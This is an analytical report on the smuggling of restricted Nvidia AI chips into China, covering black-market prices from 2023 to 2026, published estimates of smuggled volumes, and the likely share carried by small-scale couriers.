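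If each of those people had advertised the server they hoped to buy, a single machine could have produced dozens of offers. There may also have been no machine at all. The story is one broker's recollection of an unusually frantic period, when gold dealers, former bitcoin miners and beauty salon owners had entered the business. Still, it shows why adding up listings can greatly overstate the supply. Listings can also understate it, because one seller may have many chips behind a single listing and some sellers never advertise.

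A middleman's offer can still lead to a real sale. Wu had to phone around for a server, but a dealer with good contacts may be able to deliver one, and a broker who never handles the goods can connect a buyer with someone who has them. Nvidia has emphasised the uncertainty, referring in 2025 to "anonymous traders claiming to possess Blackwell systems" and pointing out that they could not provide the support customers want. The company has an interest in making the black market look small, while traders want their own access to look reliable.

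Purchase records are much better evidence than listings. For the Times investigation, C4ADS identified 12 state-affiliated organisations in China that had bought restricted Nvidia chips after the controls began. The Journal found procurement documents showing that universities and research institutes had bought limited quantities of chips, including H100s, from resellers in China. Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences were among the main buyers. The more recent C4ADS study, which found the institute that bought four A100s, covered only six months of government records. Private buyers leave no public record, and they may account for most of the retail trade.

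These records show that some resellers deliver, though many of the chips may have come from bulk diversion. Liu's *Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling to China Becomes an Industry* describes an electric appliance company in eastern China that ordered 300 servers with eight H100s each, for $120 million, through a broker in Malaysia. 世界新聞網 reports that prosecutors in Taiwan accuse a group of sending 74 B300 servers to Chinese customers.

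In *Chip smuggling*, Epoch AI separates evidence of diversion abroad from evidence of resale inside China, and considers it likely that some chips appear in both. Its table marks several cases as both diversion and resale, including the Shenzhen merchant's 60 A100s and a deal of about 2,000 chips that matches the $103 million shipment in the Times report. Adding the resellers' sales to the smugglers' shipments would count those chips twice.

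A serial number can connect a machine in China to its manufacturer. Bloomberg used one to identify the GB300 rack in Shanghai, and The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* adds that a second company's loan application described a Blackwell server at the same site. But Bloomberg could not learn who first bought the rack, because Gigabyte declined to say. To trace a card in a Huaqiangbei shop, an investigator would need both its serial number and a manufacturer or distributor willing to check sales records.

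## What do the chips sell for, and what is a carried card worth?

Most known prices on the Chinese market are asking prices, because reporters can get a quote far more easily than proof of a sale. In June 2023, two vendors in Huaqiangbei, Shenzhen, quoted Reuters $20,000 for each A100. That was double the usual price, according to The Japan Times (2023), so a chip bought abroad for about $10,000 could sell in Shenzhen for about $10,000 more.

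### Prices from 2023 to 2026

By early 2025 the premium on some products was small. CTech, summarising a Wall Street Journal report from March, describes dealers who charged only modestly more for a server with eight H200s than sellers in unrestricted markets did. The dealers claimed they could deliver a few dozen servers immediately and hundreds within a month. Fudzilla reports that in July the Financial Times found a premium of about 50 percent on eight-chip B200 racks, whose price had fallen from 4 million yuan when they first appeared in China.

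Prices then rose steeply. Four industry sources spoke to Reuters in April 2026, as The Standard's *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China* reports. The Financial Times interviewed Chinese chip traders in June, and *美管制難擋中企強勁需求 輝達AI晶片黑市價翻倍*, from the Taiwanese news site UDN, details what they said. The Washington Post collected its quotes in November. Vendors also discussed gaming cards with the South China Morning Post that month, according to Mint.

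| Date | Product | Price in China | Price abroad | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | One A100 | $20,000 | About $10,000 | Two vendors' quotes, The Japan Times |
| March 2025 | Server with eight H200s | About $250,000 | Slightly lower | Traders' accounts, CTech |
| July 2025 | Rack with eight B200s | 3 to 3.5 million yuan ($420,000 to $490,000) | About a third lower | Going rate; the newspaper also saw sales contracts, Fudzilla |
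| Late 2025 | Server with eight B300s | About 4 million yuan ($560,000) | About $500,000 | Industry sources, The Standard |
| April 2026 | Server with eight B300s | About 7 million yuan ($1 million) | About $550,000 | Industry sources, The Standard |
| June 2026 | Server with eight B300s | Over 8 million yuan ($1.2 million) | About $400,000 | Traders' accounts, UDN |
| November 2026 | Server with eight B300s | $3 million to $3.4 million | $500,000 to $600,000 | Sellers' quotes, Tom's Hardware |
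| Late 2025 to June 2026 | Server with A100s | From about 200,000 to about 600,000 yuan ($28,000 to $90,000) | Not reported | One trader's account, UDN |
| January to June 2026 | One RTX PRO 6000 | From about 50,000 to as much as 130,000 yuan ($7,500 to $19,000) | Not reported | Traders' accounts, UDN |
| November 2026 | One RTX 5090 | About 50,000 yuan ($7,500), after a peak above 60,000 | Not reported | Vendors' quotes, Mint |

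The dollar values in brackets assume about 7.1 yuan to the dollar in 2025 and 6.7 in 2026. UDN converted both yuan and dollar prices into Taiwan dollars, and its figures imply the 2026 rate. Mint's conversion for November implies almost the same rate.

Several English-language accounts of the June prices use other exchange rates. OODA Loop's *Nvidia’s banned AI chips double in price on China’s black market* puts 8 million yuan at $1.1 million, which is slightly low. Tom's Hardware's *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* is further off, valuing 600,000 yuan (about $90,000) at $82,000 in one paragraph and $67,000 in the next. The $67,000 figure implies nine yuan to the dollar, which is roughly what a British pound cost, so the writer may have converted into pounds and added a dollar sign.

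The American price of a B300 server is also uncertain. The Financial Times gives about $400,000 for the DGX B300, Nvidia's own-brand model, while Reuters' sources said $550,000 for a B300 server without naming a brand. Depending on which price is used, Chinese buyers in June were paying three times the American price or a little over twice as much. Nvidia does not publish a price, so the November figure of $500,000 to $600,000 is an estimate, which The Insider attributes to Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution.

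No price in the table comes from a record of a single completed sale. The B200 price comes closest, because the Financial Times reviewed contracts for more than $1 billion worth of restricted chips. The electric appliance company's order for 300 H100 servers works out to $400,000 per server, or $50,000 per chip, including each chip's share of the rest of the server.

Judging by rents, some of the November quotes were probably too high for an ordinary buyer. In April, Reuters' sources said a B300 server rented for as much as 190,000 yuan a month on a one-year contract. An owner who had paid 7 million yuan would recover the money in about three years, ignoring electricity and other costs. At 20 million yuan, the price Wu quoted to the Post, it would take almost nine years. Rents may have risen since April, but probably not as much as the price, which had nearly tripled. Wu said the same server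 had cost $2 million two months earlier, and he worried that demand would become very low if the price kept rising.

### The margin on six cards and on one server

The student made his trip in autumn 2023, a few months after Reuters collected its A100 quotes, so those prices give a rough idea of what his luggage was worth to its owner. If he carried six A100s, bought at the usual price and sold at the vendors' asking price, they would have cost $60,000 and sold for $120,000. His $600 courier's fee would have been one percent of the $60,000 gross margin, leaving $59,400 to cover the broker, the reseller and the risk of losing a shipment.

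The Wall Street Journal reports that the student received his money after he arrived, so a failed trip would cost the owner $60,000 for the chips but no fee. If one trip in ten failed, the average profit would be 0.9 × $59,400 − 0.1 × $60,000, or about $47,500 a trip. The owner would lose money on average only if more than about half of all trips failed. No one has published a failure rate, and a small trader might give up long before that point, because one lost suitcase wipes out the profit from a successful one. The fee hardly matters, since paying the courier ten times as much would still leave a profit of $54,000 on a successful trip.

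For servers, a criminal case gives a better estimate than asking prices do. Taiwanese prosecutors allege that a group made about $21 million in profit on 74 B300 servers, 世界新聞網 reports. That is about $284,000 per server, almost five times the profit on the six cards. But a server also requires a much larger outlay. If the group paid $500,000 for each one, its profit was a little under 60 percent of what it spent, compared with nearly 100 percent for the A100s.

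In a single seizure, Taiwanese authorities took another 56 servers that the group had tried to smuggle, according to The Business Times' *Taiwan indicts Nvidia manager after chip smuggling probe*. At $500,000 each, they would have cost $28 million, more than the alleged profit on the 74 that got through, though it is unclear who had paid for them. A trader who sends cards six at a time can lose only a small part of the stock in any one seizure.

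Both margins grew in 2026. The price of an RTX PRO 6000 rose by up to 80,000 yuan between January and June, or about $72,000 for six cards. If the price abroad stayed the same, nearly all of that was extra profit. Over a similar period, the price of one B300 server rose by about $600,000. At the November quotes, a server bought for $600,000 and sold for $3 million would make a profit of $2.4 million, 40 times the margin on the six A100s, if a buyer paid the quoted price.

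### Why prices rose in 2026

Traders told the Financial Times that supply had suffered badly since late 2025, when the US government stepped up its investigations. In March 2026 American authorities prosecuted Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of Supermicro, in the $2.5 billion diversion case, and Reuters' sources said the shortage of B300 servers followed. One trader quoted in Il Sole 24 Ore's *In China, Nvidia chips are selling at record prices* said the loopholes had narrowed and the trade was becoming riskier for intermediaries. Intermediaries usually want more money for taking more risk, so prices can rise even before fewer chips arrive.

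Authorities in Taiwan and Malaysia then opened their own investigations, which disrupted the routes traders used to re-export chips. The Taiwanese investigation led to an indictment in August 2026, in which prosecutors accused nine people, including a senior Nvidia manager and two senior Supermicro employees, of organising the shipment of the 74 servers to China through Japan and Indonesia.

Chinese customs also cut off the supply of H200s, which had been relatively plentiful in China. The Insider reports that the US Commerce Department approved the sale of almost 580,000 Nvidia chips to Chinese companies early in the year, but traders said customs officers had orders from above to keep the H200 out. Months after the approval, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed that Nvidia had not sold a single H200 to a Chinese company. Buyers turned to older chips and to gaming processors that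 workshops can convert for AI. One trader said A100s sold almost as soon as they went on offer because companies had no choice but to buy old products.

Demand was growing at the same time. Three Chinese AI developers reported that usage of their models in February and March was up to six or seven times as high as in December, according to a Morgan Stanley note that Reuters cites. Memory chips also became more expensive, which raised the cost of servers everywhere. But between late 2025 and April 2026, the price of a B300 server rose by only about 10 percent in the United States and by 75 percent in China, so most of the Chinese increase must have had causes specific to China.

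Rental prices support the traders' account. When the Financial Times compared the main rental platforms in China and the United States in 2026, Chinese prices had caught up with American ones, and some were higher. Two years earlier, smuggled chips had been so abundant that renting one was usually cheaper in China. This is better evidence than traders' claims about their own stock, though strong demand would also raise rents.

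In November the supply of new servers came under further pressure. Nvidia told manufacturing partners such as Dell and Supermicro to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to three people cited in CNA's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia*, a republished Financial Times article. They said it was unclear whether the halt was temporary, because the companies were still working out how to comply with the new American licence rules. Nvidia declined to comment.

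Business Standard's *Nvidia halts shipments of AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries* reports that the news came out on 26 November, the same week as the New York Post's article from Huaqiangbei. The halt is therefore very unlikely to have depleted stocks in Shenzhen before sellers there gave their quotes. They were more likely charging more because they expected a shortage. The trader who told the Post that supplies would soon run out also predicted that a server could cost $4.5 million within two months.

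Gaming cards became cheaper in the same month. The price of the RTX 5090 had jumped in October on rumours that Nvidia would make fewer consumer chips, and it fell by about a sixth after the company denied them. The much weaker RTX 5060, which US controls do not cover, also became cheaper. Vendors in Huaqiangbei blamed earlier stockpiling and weak local demand, and largely dismissed the tighter export checks as a cause. A courier's load of RTX 5090s could thus lose a sixth of its value in a month without any change in enforcement.

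### Would closing the bulk routes help couriers?

Higher prices make smuggling small lots more attractive. A broker can pay a courier several times the old fee and still earn more than in 2023. The largest prosecutions have targeted people who moved dozens or hundreds of servers. If prosecutors and manufacturers close the bulk routes, some traders might split their shipments into loads too small to attract attention.

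Weight is the main obstacle for couriers. An eight-chip B200 rack weighs about 150 kilograms, according to Fudzilla, and the cards that couriers can carry only partly meet the needs of a buyer who wants B300s.

Couriers also need someone who can buy the chips abroad. Nvidia's halt covers servers, but the American rule that prompted it also requires licences for single accelerators in the same four countries. A courier's broker in Singapore may therefore find fewer sellers or have to pay them more. Workstation and gaming cards are easier to find, so if couriers take over some of the trade, they will probably carry more of these than data centre chips.

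Chinese customs may deter smugglers more than American prosecutors do. Several traders told the Financial Times that H200s were still available through special channels, and that buyers usually bought them in Hong Kong and then arranged informal transport to the mainland. According to UDN, one trader said that nobody dared to use one such method on a large scale, because "you can violate American rules, but China is not so easy to deal with". This caution favours small lots, but it also suggests that the total volume will stay small.

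These H200 purchases are the closest thing to a reported shift towards couriers, but no published investigation appears to have documented one. The traders did not say how many chips went this way, whether anyone carried them in luggage, or whether the practice had grown as the bulk routes closed. The last clear change reporters described, in early 2025, was from couriers to freight.

In the first half of 2026, the RTX PRO 6000, a workstation card that couriers can carry, rose to as much as 2.6 times its January price, while the B300 server, which nobody can carry, roughly doubled. If couriers had quickly made up for the missing supply, the card should have risen less than the server, so they evidently did not bring in enough cards to hold the price down. Prices are a weak test, however, because couriers may still have brought in more cards than before while buyers who could no longer afford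 a B300 server competed for them.

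## How many chips does the small-volume trade move?

No published estimate covers the small-volume trade alone. Researchers have estimated the total number of chips smuggled into China, but those totals include both a courier's six cards and consignments of servers. The closest available figure comes from 2023, when nearly all documented chip smuggling was small-scale.

In October 2023, Grunewald and Aird estimated in *AI chip smuggling into China* that hundreds of controlled chips would reach China that year, with a 95 percent interval of 25 to 5,000. *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, also gave a best guess in the hundreds but allowed for the low thousands. Grunewald co-wrote both papers, so the second estimate does little to confirm the first. At the time, independent entrepreneurs seemed to drive the trade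 more than state-backed networks did.

Larger operations soon followed. Gregory C. Allen told the House science committee in written testimony that there was no public evidence of large-scale Nvidia smuggling before October 2023. His industry sources said that large operations were moving H100s by early 2024. In mid-2024 journalists interviewed people in eight separate networks, each of which provided evidence of completed deals worth more than $100 million. At $50,000 a chip, the price in the appliance company's order, each network would have moved at least 2,000 H100s. The total would be at least 16,000, more than three times the top of Grunewald and Aird's interval for all of 2023.

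### How Epoch AI estimated the total

In the most recent full estimate, from April 2026, Epoch AI put the computing power smuggled into China by the end of 2025 at a median of 660,000 H100 equivalents, with a 90 percent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of all the computing power in China. The estimate excludes chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres.

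Epoch AI made two separate estimates, one by counting chips that disappeared from legitimate supply chains abroad and the other by modelling sales inside China. A smuggled chip normally passes through both stages, so the two estimates should roughly agree.

The count of diverted chips starts from public allegations and reported cases:

| Alleged or reported case | Chips | H100e | Main model |
|---|---|---|---|
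| Supermicro employees | About 80,000 | About 141,000 | Half B200s |
| Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore | 50,000 | About 111,000 | 80 percent B200s |
| Aperia | About 10,000 | About 10,000 | H100s |
| Li Ming | About 5,600 | About 5,600 | H100s |
| "Mike", a broker | 4,800 | 4,800 | Not stated |
| "William", broker of the appliance company's order | 2,400 | 2,400 | H100s |
| Leslie Zhou, the $103 million shipment | About 2,000 | About 2,000 | Not stated |
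| Hao Global | 1,776 | 1,776 | H100s |
| ALX Solutions | About 1,600 | About 1,600 | H100s |
| Janford Realtor | 400 | 126 | A100s |
| Shenzhen merchant | 60 | 19 | A100s |
| College student | 6 | 1.9 | A100s |
| **Epoch AI's total** | **About 157,000** | **About 282,000** | |

The first two cases account for more than 80 percent of the chips, and both counts are uncertain. The Supermicro indictment explicitly alleges only that $510 million worth of servers reached China, though other passages suggest that prosecutors believe at least half of the $2.5 billion did. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, and Nvidia catalogued the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The 50,000 figure is the difference, and some of those chips may never have gone to China.

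Epoch AI therefore discounted the cases before scaling them up. It counted between half and all of the Supermicro hardware and between none and all of the missing Megaspeed chips. It then reduced all the counts by about a fifth, because some reports may be false or exaggerated. Finally, it divided the result by a detection rate, the share of all diverted computing power that investigators and journalists have found. Its median estimate of that rate is 25 percent.

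Using the midpoint of each range gives a rough estimate. Three quarters of the Supermicro hardware, half of Megaspeed's and all of the rest come to about 190,000 H100e. Subtracting a fifth leaves about 150,000. If that is a quarter of the true amount, the total is about 600,000. Epoch AI ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a random value for each uncertain input and records the results. Its median was 530,000.

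Nobody has measured the detection rate, so Epoch AI used tax evasion and corporate fraud as reference points, putting their detection rates at 25 and 33 percent. It considered a range of 10 to 80 percent, although a footnote gives the upper limit as 60. In the rough calculation, a 10 percent rate gives a total of about 1.5 million H100e, and an 80 percent rate gives about 190,000. Those totals nearly match the published interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million for this half of the estimate, so uncertainty about detection could account for most of the interval's width.

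For sales inside China, Epoch AI multiplied the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sells. It assumed 38 to 150 sellers in 2024 and 20 to 200 in 2025, each generally selling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. It allowed for larger sellers during the months in 2025 when the US had blocked H20 sales to China, because the Financial Times had reported that one company, Gate of the Era, sold almost $400 million worth of chips in that period. It then scaled up the result to include chips that end users import themselves, assuming that about 82 percent pass through the open grey market. The median estimate was 700,000 H100e.

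Most sellers in this model are not small traders. The range is 204 to 12,000 chips a year, and its midpoint on a logarithmic scale is about 1,600 a year, or 130 a month. A broker who supplied a seller of that size with six cards at a time would have to send a courier about five times a week.

Epoch AI blended the two results, giving more weight to the one for diverted chips because indictments contain specific quantities. The blended estimate is about 169,000 chips in 2024 and 280,000 in 2025.

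### How the other estimates compare

The 2024 figure is close to an earlier one from CNAS. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) gives a median estimate of around 140,000 chips for that year. Grunewald and Fist modelled two routes, neither of which describes couriers. In one, shell companies buy fairly small numbers of chips from resellers abroad and send them to China. In the other, between one and ten cloud companies each order 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and divert at least 40 percent of them. They gave a 75 percent chance that smugglers mainly used the shell companies, a 20 percent chance that they used both routes, and a 5 percent chance that the whole framework was wrong.

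This median replaced an estimate from 2023, when CNAS gave a 50 percent chance that more than 12,500 chips would reach China illegally in 2024 if smugglers made a concerted effort. That earlier figure was not a count of small lots. The later estimate was 11 times as high because reporters had since found brokers who sold hundreds or thousands of chips at a time.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* extended the series to 2025, estimating 312,000 H100e for that year and about 452,000 in total. The total counts each of the 140,000 chips from 2024 as a full H100. Epoch AI converts the 2024 estimate to 103,000 H100e because some of the chips were A100s.

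| Source | Year | Chips, median and 90 percent interval | H100e, median and 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000 to 772,000) | 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000) |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 (66,000 to 440,000) | 159,000 (64,000 to 419,000) |
| ChinaTalk | 2025 | 216,000 (123,000 to 388,000) | 312,000 (176,000 to 565,000) |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 280,000 (110,000 to 751,000) | 480,000 (189,000 to 1,289,000) |

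These figures come from Epoch AI's comparison, which gives the CNAS median as 136,000 rather than the rounded 140,000. The estimates for 2025 differ more in computing power than in number of chips, mainly because Epoch AI assumes that B200s and B300s made up about half of that year's chips.

The three estimates agree fairly well, but they aren't independent. Epoch AI took its number of sellers for 2024 and most of its sales volumes from Grunewald and Fist, and ChinaTalk started from their result. All three also rely on the same few newspaper investigations. A single case can change them substantially. ChinaTalk's simulation gave a median of 240,000 H100e for 2025 before the Supermicro charges became public, and the charges raised it by 30 percent.

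Trade statistics offer a partly separate check on the bulk trade. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, which would be about 100,000 chips at the ratio of dollars to chips in the Supermicro case. Like other trade data, these figures miss chips carried undeclared in luggage.

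### What share of the known cases is small?

The published figures allow three rough calculations of the small-volume share, though no source has made them. The simplest uses the table of cases, in which the Shenzhen merchant's 60 A100s and the student's six are 66 of the roughly 157,000 chips, or 0.04 percent. They account for less than 0.01 percent of the computing power.

Even this may overstate the small trade, because the merchant is a borderline case. Without him, the only small-volume smuggler in the table is a student who made his trip in autumn 2023, before the two years that Epoch AI's yearly estimates cover.

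But the table is a poor sample of the trade. Prosecutors have more reason to spend years on a case worth billions of dollars than on a suitcase of chips, and large shipments leave invoices, bank transfers and customs declarations that reporters can find. The student's trip became public because he talked to the Wall Street Journal.

To count toward the 157,000, a case also needs a reported number of chips. Epoch AI lists the Journal's finding that many sellers could get dozens of chips a month, but leaves the chip count blank because the newspaper gave no total. The best evidence of small-volume trade therefore adds nothing to that figure. Epoch AI still infers from the newspaper reports that sellers in China move a substantial quantity of chips, "much of it at a small scale".

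The small-lot count leaves out some small shipments. Excluding the single day that dominates the data, C4ADS found exports worth about $4.7 million, which would be about 235 chips at $20,000 each. Adding them would more than quadruple the count but raise its share only to about 0.2 percent. Not all of them belong to the small-volume trade, though, because they went as company freight.

### What could the small sellers handle?

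A second calculation starts with the Journal's 70 or so distributors. If the "dozens" of chips a month that many of them could get means two dozen, and every one of the 70 moved that many, they would sell about 20,000 chips a year:

70 sellers × 24 chips × 12 months = 20,160 chips

The low ends of Grunewald and Fist's ranges give a smaller figure. They considered 38 sellers a plausible minimum, and their lowest sales volume was 17 chips a month, or 204 a year:

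38 sellers × 204 chips = 7,752 chips

These two results are about 12 and 5 percent of the 169,000 chips that Epoch AI estimates for 2024. They are again simple arithmetic, not published estimates. The lower one doesn't depend on the choice of 38 sellers. According to Grunewald and Fist, the Journal's reporters verified 25 distributors, which would have sold 7,200 chips a year at two dozen a month each.

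Both results estimate how many chips small sellers might sell. The number that crosses the border in small lots is probably lower, because a distributor who sells 24 cards a month may have bought them all from someone who imported hundreds. If half of the resellers' stock arrived in small lots, the two results would fall to about 10,000 and 4,000 chips. That share is a guess, because no investigation has measured it.

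Two other problems make the results too high. The sellers told reporters how many chips they could get, which may be more than they sold. And when several middlemen pass a card along, each may count it in his own monthly figure.

Other errors make the estimate too low. Some sellers never advertise, and Grunewald and Fist thought there might be as many as 150. At two dozen chips a month each, 150 sellers would move about 43,000 a year. Some people also carry cards home for their own laboratory or company without using a seller. Epoch AI expects direct smuggling by end users to be a small part of the total flow, but it could be a larger part of the small-volume trade, since a researcher who needs only two cards could carry them home.

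Online stock figures are a weak guide to the size of the trade. In late 2024, Grunewald and Fist searched Baidu Tieba, a Chinese forum, and the shopping sites JD.com and Taobao for H100s and H200s. They found 57 listings for servers and 75 for single cards. Card sellers who mentioned their stock had about 400 on average, and multiplying that by 75 listings gives 30,000 cards. But Grunewald and Fist considered the data patchy and probably unreliable, and only some sellers on Baidu Tieba gave quantities.

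The 30,000 listed cards are not evidence of a courier trade of that size. If the stock figures are accurate, a seller with 400 cards would have needed about 67 courier deliveries of six cards each, and more likely bought from a bulk importer. If the figures are false, they are no guide to supply.

### How many trips would it take?

A third approach is to pick a share of the total and calculate how many courier trips it would take. One percent of Epoch AI's figure of 280,000 chips for 2025 is 2,800. At six cards a trip, the student's load, that would take about 470 trips, or nine a week. Ten percent would take about 4,700 trips, or 13 a day.

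One percent of the 480,000 H100e of computing power for 2025 is 4,800 H100e. A courier with six A100s carries only about 1.9 H100e, so moving that much would take about 2,500 trips, or seven a day. With six H100s per trip, it would take 800 trips. All of these figures come from simple division, and no researcher has counted actual trips.

| Share of the 2025 total | Cards needed | Trips a year | Trips a day |
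|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent of the chips | 2,800 | About 470 | 1.3 |
| 10 percent of the chips | 28,000 | About 4,700 | 13 |
| 1 percent of the H100e, all H100 cards | 4,800 | 800 | 2.2 |
| 1 percent of the H100e, all A100 cards | About 15,200 | About 2,500 | 7 |
| 10 percent of the H100e, all A100 cards | About 152,000 | About 25,000 | 69 |

The scenario in the last row is close to impossible. According to ChinaTalk, China bought about 198,000 A100s in the roughly two years when Nvidia could legally sell them there. Couriers would have had to bring in three quarters as many in a single year, when the chip was already five years old.

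Moving 1 percent of the chips by courier looks quite feasible. Nine brokers could do it if each sent one courier a week. Nine couriers a week would be hard to notice among the people who fly from Singapore or cross from Hong Kong, especially if customs officers aren't looking for AI chips. At $10,000 a card, the year's supply would cost about $28 million, far less than some single server orders.

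At 10 percent, the trade would need about 90 brokers each sending a courier every week. That is more than the number of distributors the Journal found advertising, and most distributors probably don't run couriers of their own. The brokers would also have to find 28,000 cards abroad in small purchases. If customs stopped even one courier in a hundred, there would have been about 47 seizures in 2025. English-language reports contain no clear case, but that is only weak evidence that there were none.

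The assumption of six cards a trip comes from a single case. Moving 1 percent of the chips would take 1,400 trips if couriers usually carried two cards, or about 120 if most small lots were parcels of two dozen. Losses matter much less. Grunewald and Aird assumed that about 2 percent of smuggled chips would be lost to inspections, damage or theft, which would add only about ten trips to the 470.

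### A plausible range

Together, the calculations suggest that the small-volume trade moves between a few hundred and about 20,000 chips a year, or roughly 0.1 to 7 percent of Epoch AI's chip count for 2025. The lower end is about what researchers estimated for all chip smuggling in 2023. The upper end assumes that all 70 sellers are real, that each sells two dozen chips every month, and that none of those chips come from a bulk importer. It would also require couriers to make about nine trips a day.

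The low thousands, or about 1 percent of the chips, seems the most likely part of the range. That number requires only a few active brokers and allows for some growth since 2023. This is a judgement, not a statistical result, because none of the three calculations is based on a random sample.

The small-volume trade's share of smuggled computing power is probably lower than its share of smuggled chips. By Epoch AI's figures, the average chip smuggled in 2025 supplied about 1.7 H100e, while an A100 supplies less than a third of an H100e. At that rate, 20,000 A100s would have supplied only about 1.3 percent of the year's smuggled computing power, as much as 320 servers with eight B200s each. If all 20,000 were H100s, they would have supplied about 4 percent.

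Epoch AI's case tables list A100s, H100s and B200s, which are all data centre chips. If small traders mostly carry gaming and workstation cards, such as RTX 5090s and RTX PRO 6000s, they may move many more cards than these calculations suggest, but this would not change the share of data centre chips.

Small traders' share of smuggled chips also depends on the size of the bulk trade. If couriers brought in 2,800 chips in 2023, they could have accounted for most of the smuggling that year, but the same number in 2025 would have been 1 percent of the total. The estimates stop at the end of 2025. If the prosecutions of 2026 have since cut bulk diversion in half, small traders could have doubled their share without moving any more chips.

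CNAS wrote in 2023 that illegal imports should ideally stay at tens or hundreds of chips a year, well below what one AI developer needed. Couriers alone may bring in more than that. But CNAS was worried about a single developer combining chips to train a large model, and six-card deliveries to different buyers leave the chips spread out.

### How undetected trips could change it

The largest possible error comes from the detection rate. Epoch AI's 25 percent is for smuggled computing power as a whole. It chose a fairly high rate because investigators who identify a smuggler can often trace earlier shipments too, but that applies mainly to repeat offenders. A student who carries chips once as a favour has no earlier shipments to trace. Investigators would have to catch a broker before they could trace his, and he may keep few records.

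Epoch AI estimates that about 466,000 chips reached China by the end of 2025. The known small-volume cases involve 66 chips. If small lots made up 1 percent of the total, those 66 would be only about one in every 70 chips that small traders moved, a detection rate of 1.4 percent. If small lots made up 10 percent, the 66 chips would be about one in 700.

Neither rate is absurd, because reporters found one courier willing to describe his trip and had no systematic way to find others. But a low detection rate is unproven, and assuming one would justify almost any number. The limits on supply and the number of brokers are better reasons to doubt a 10 percent share than the lack of known cases.

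Reporting can also be biased towards the small trade. Grunewald and Fist expect journalists to hear more about large orders than small ones, but visitors to an electronics market will meet shopkeepers who sell a few cards at a time. A company that smuggles servers for its own data centre doesn't need a shop, so counting shops can make retail sales look more important than they are.

### Which data would narrow the range

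The most useful missing fact is how resellers get their stock. Researchers could ask a sample of them about their latest deliveries, though the sellers might lie. Serial numbers would be better evidence. A manufacturer could trace a few dozen cards from different shops in Shenzhen and check its sales records to see whether they had left the factory in large orders or been sold one at a time through ordinary retailers. Cards from a large order could still have been smuggled in small batches, because someone might have split the order before the chips crossed the border, but a pattern across many cards would be informative.

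If customs officers searched a random sample of travellers' luggage for a few weeks and recorded any accelerators, analysts could estimate the number of courier trips. But there are perhaps one to 13 couriers a day across all routes, so most samples would include none.

CNAS's 2023 paper proposed a chip registry, a record of which owner should have which chip, combined with random inspections. It gave a formula for the number of inspections needed:

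n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − N/S)

Here S is the number of registered chips, N is the number of missing chips that inspectors want to detect, and p is the probability that the sample includes at least one missing chip. With a million registered chips, 229 inspections would give a 90 percent chance of detecting a loss of 10,000. For the same chance of detecting a loss of 2,800 chips, the 1 percent case, inspectors would have to check about 820. That number rises to about 8,200 with ten million registered chips.

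Such a sample would show that chips were missing but not how they had left. Analysts would have to check the owners' purchases to tell a shop that lost six cards from a company that lost 600. CNAS also suggested exempting purchases of eight chips or fewer, as long as that part of the market stayed small. The exemption would save a lot of work, but it would leave out purchases the size of the student's load, so analysts would learn very little about couriers from the inspections.

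## Who buys a handful of chips, and what can they do with them?

In 2023, vendors told Reuters that their customers were typically app developers, start-ups, researchers and gamers, and one vendor had also sold to local authorities, according to Inquirer Business. The Hong Kong start-up Pantheon Lab was negotiating for two to four A100s to run its latest AI models.

Most of the later evidence comes from notices that Chinese universities and other public bodies must publish about certain purchases. Start-ups therefore almost disappear from the evidence after 2023, though they may still be buying chips.

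### Public buyers from 2022 to 2024

A Reuters review found more than 100 tenders for A100s, according to Tom's Hardware's *Despite sanctions, Chinese military, universities, and government bodies procure Nvidia GPUs*. The University of Electronic Science and Technology of China bought a single A100 in December 2022. The Harbin Institute of Technology bought six in May 2023 to train a language model, and Tsinghua University bought about 80 after the 2022 ban. Most of the tenders required the seller to deliver and install the hardware before receiving payment, which is good reason to believe the chips arrived.

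A second review, Reuters' *China acquired recently banned Nvidia chips in Super Micro and Dell servers*, covered tenders fulfilled between November 2023 and February 2024. It identified ten buyers, including the Hubei Earthquake Administration and a space science centre, and 11 little-known retailers. No single reseller seems to have dominated this business, since there were more sellers than buyers. Nvidia replied that the products had been widely available before the restrictions and were a "negligible fraction" of its worldwide sales.

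C4ADS found the 12 state-affiliated buyers in the 2024 New York Times investigation by searching more than 100,000 procurement documents. The newspaper reported "more than a dozen" in its article, which Business Standard reprinted. The US government had put several of the buyers on its Entity List for supporting China's military modernisation, so they needed a licence to receive American goods. Others were large universities or research laboratories. C4ADS didn't publish the number of chips, so these purchases can't be added to any total.

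### What universities bought in 2025 and 2026

C4ADS (2026) later examined contracts from 1 July 2025 to 15 January 2026. It found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips for 11.9 million yuan, or $1.7 million. That is about 100 chips a year, at about $30,000 each. The buyers were in Beijing, Shanghai, Xiamen, Kunming, Changchun and Nanjing, and C4ADS reports that most had ties to the Chinese government and the defence industry.

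The four examples in C4ADS's fact sheet are weaker evidence than the total suggests. The state-owned institute's purchase of four A100s is the only awarded contract that names an accelerator. Shanghai Maritime University wanted two A800s and ten RTX 4090 gaming cards to control a container terminal remotely, but had not yet awarded the contract. The entry for Peking University's medical AI platform names an Nvidia network switch, and the entry for Minzu University of China lists only a "facial recognition server".

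Reuters' *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* gives more detail on individual purchases. It draws on 26 procurement and corporate records from 2026:

| Buyer | Date | Purchase | Price in yuan | Yuan per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
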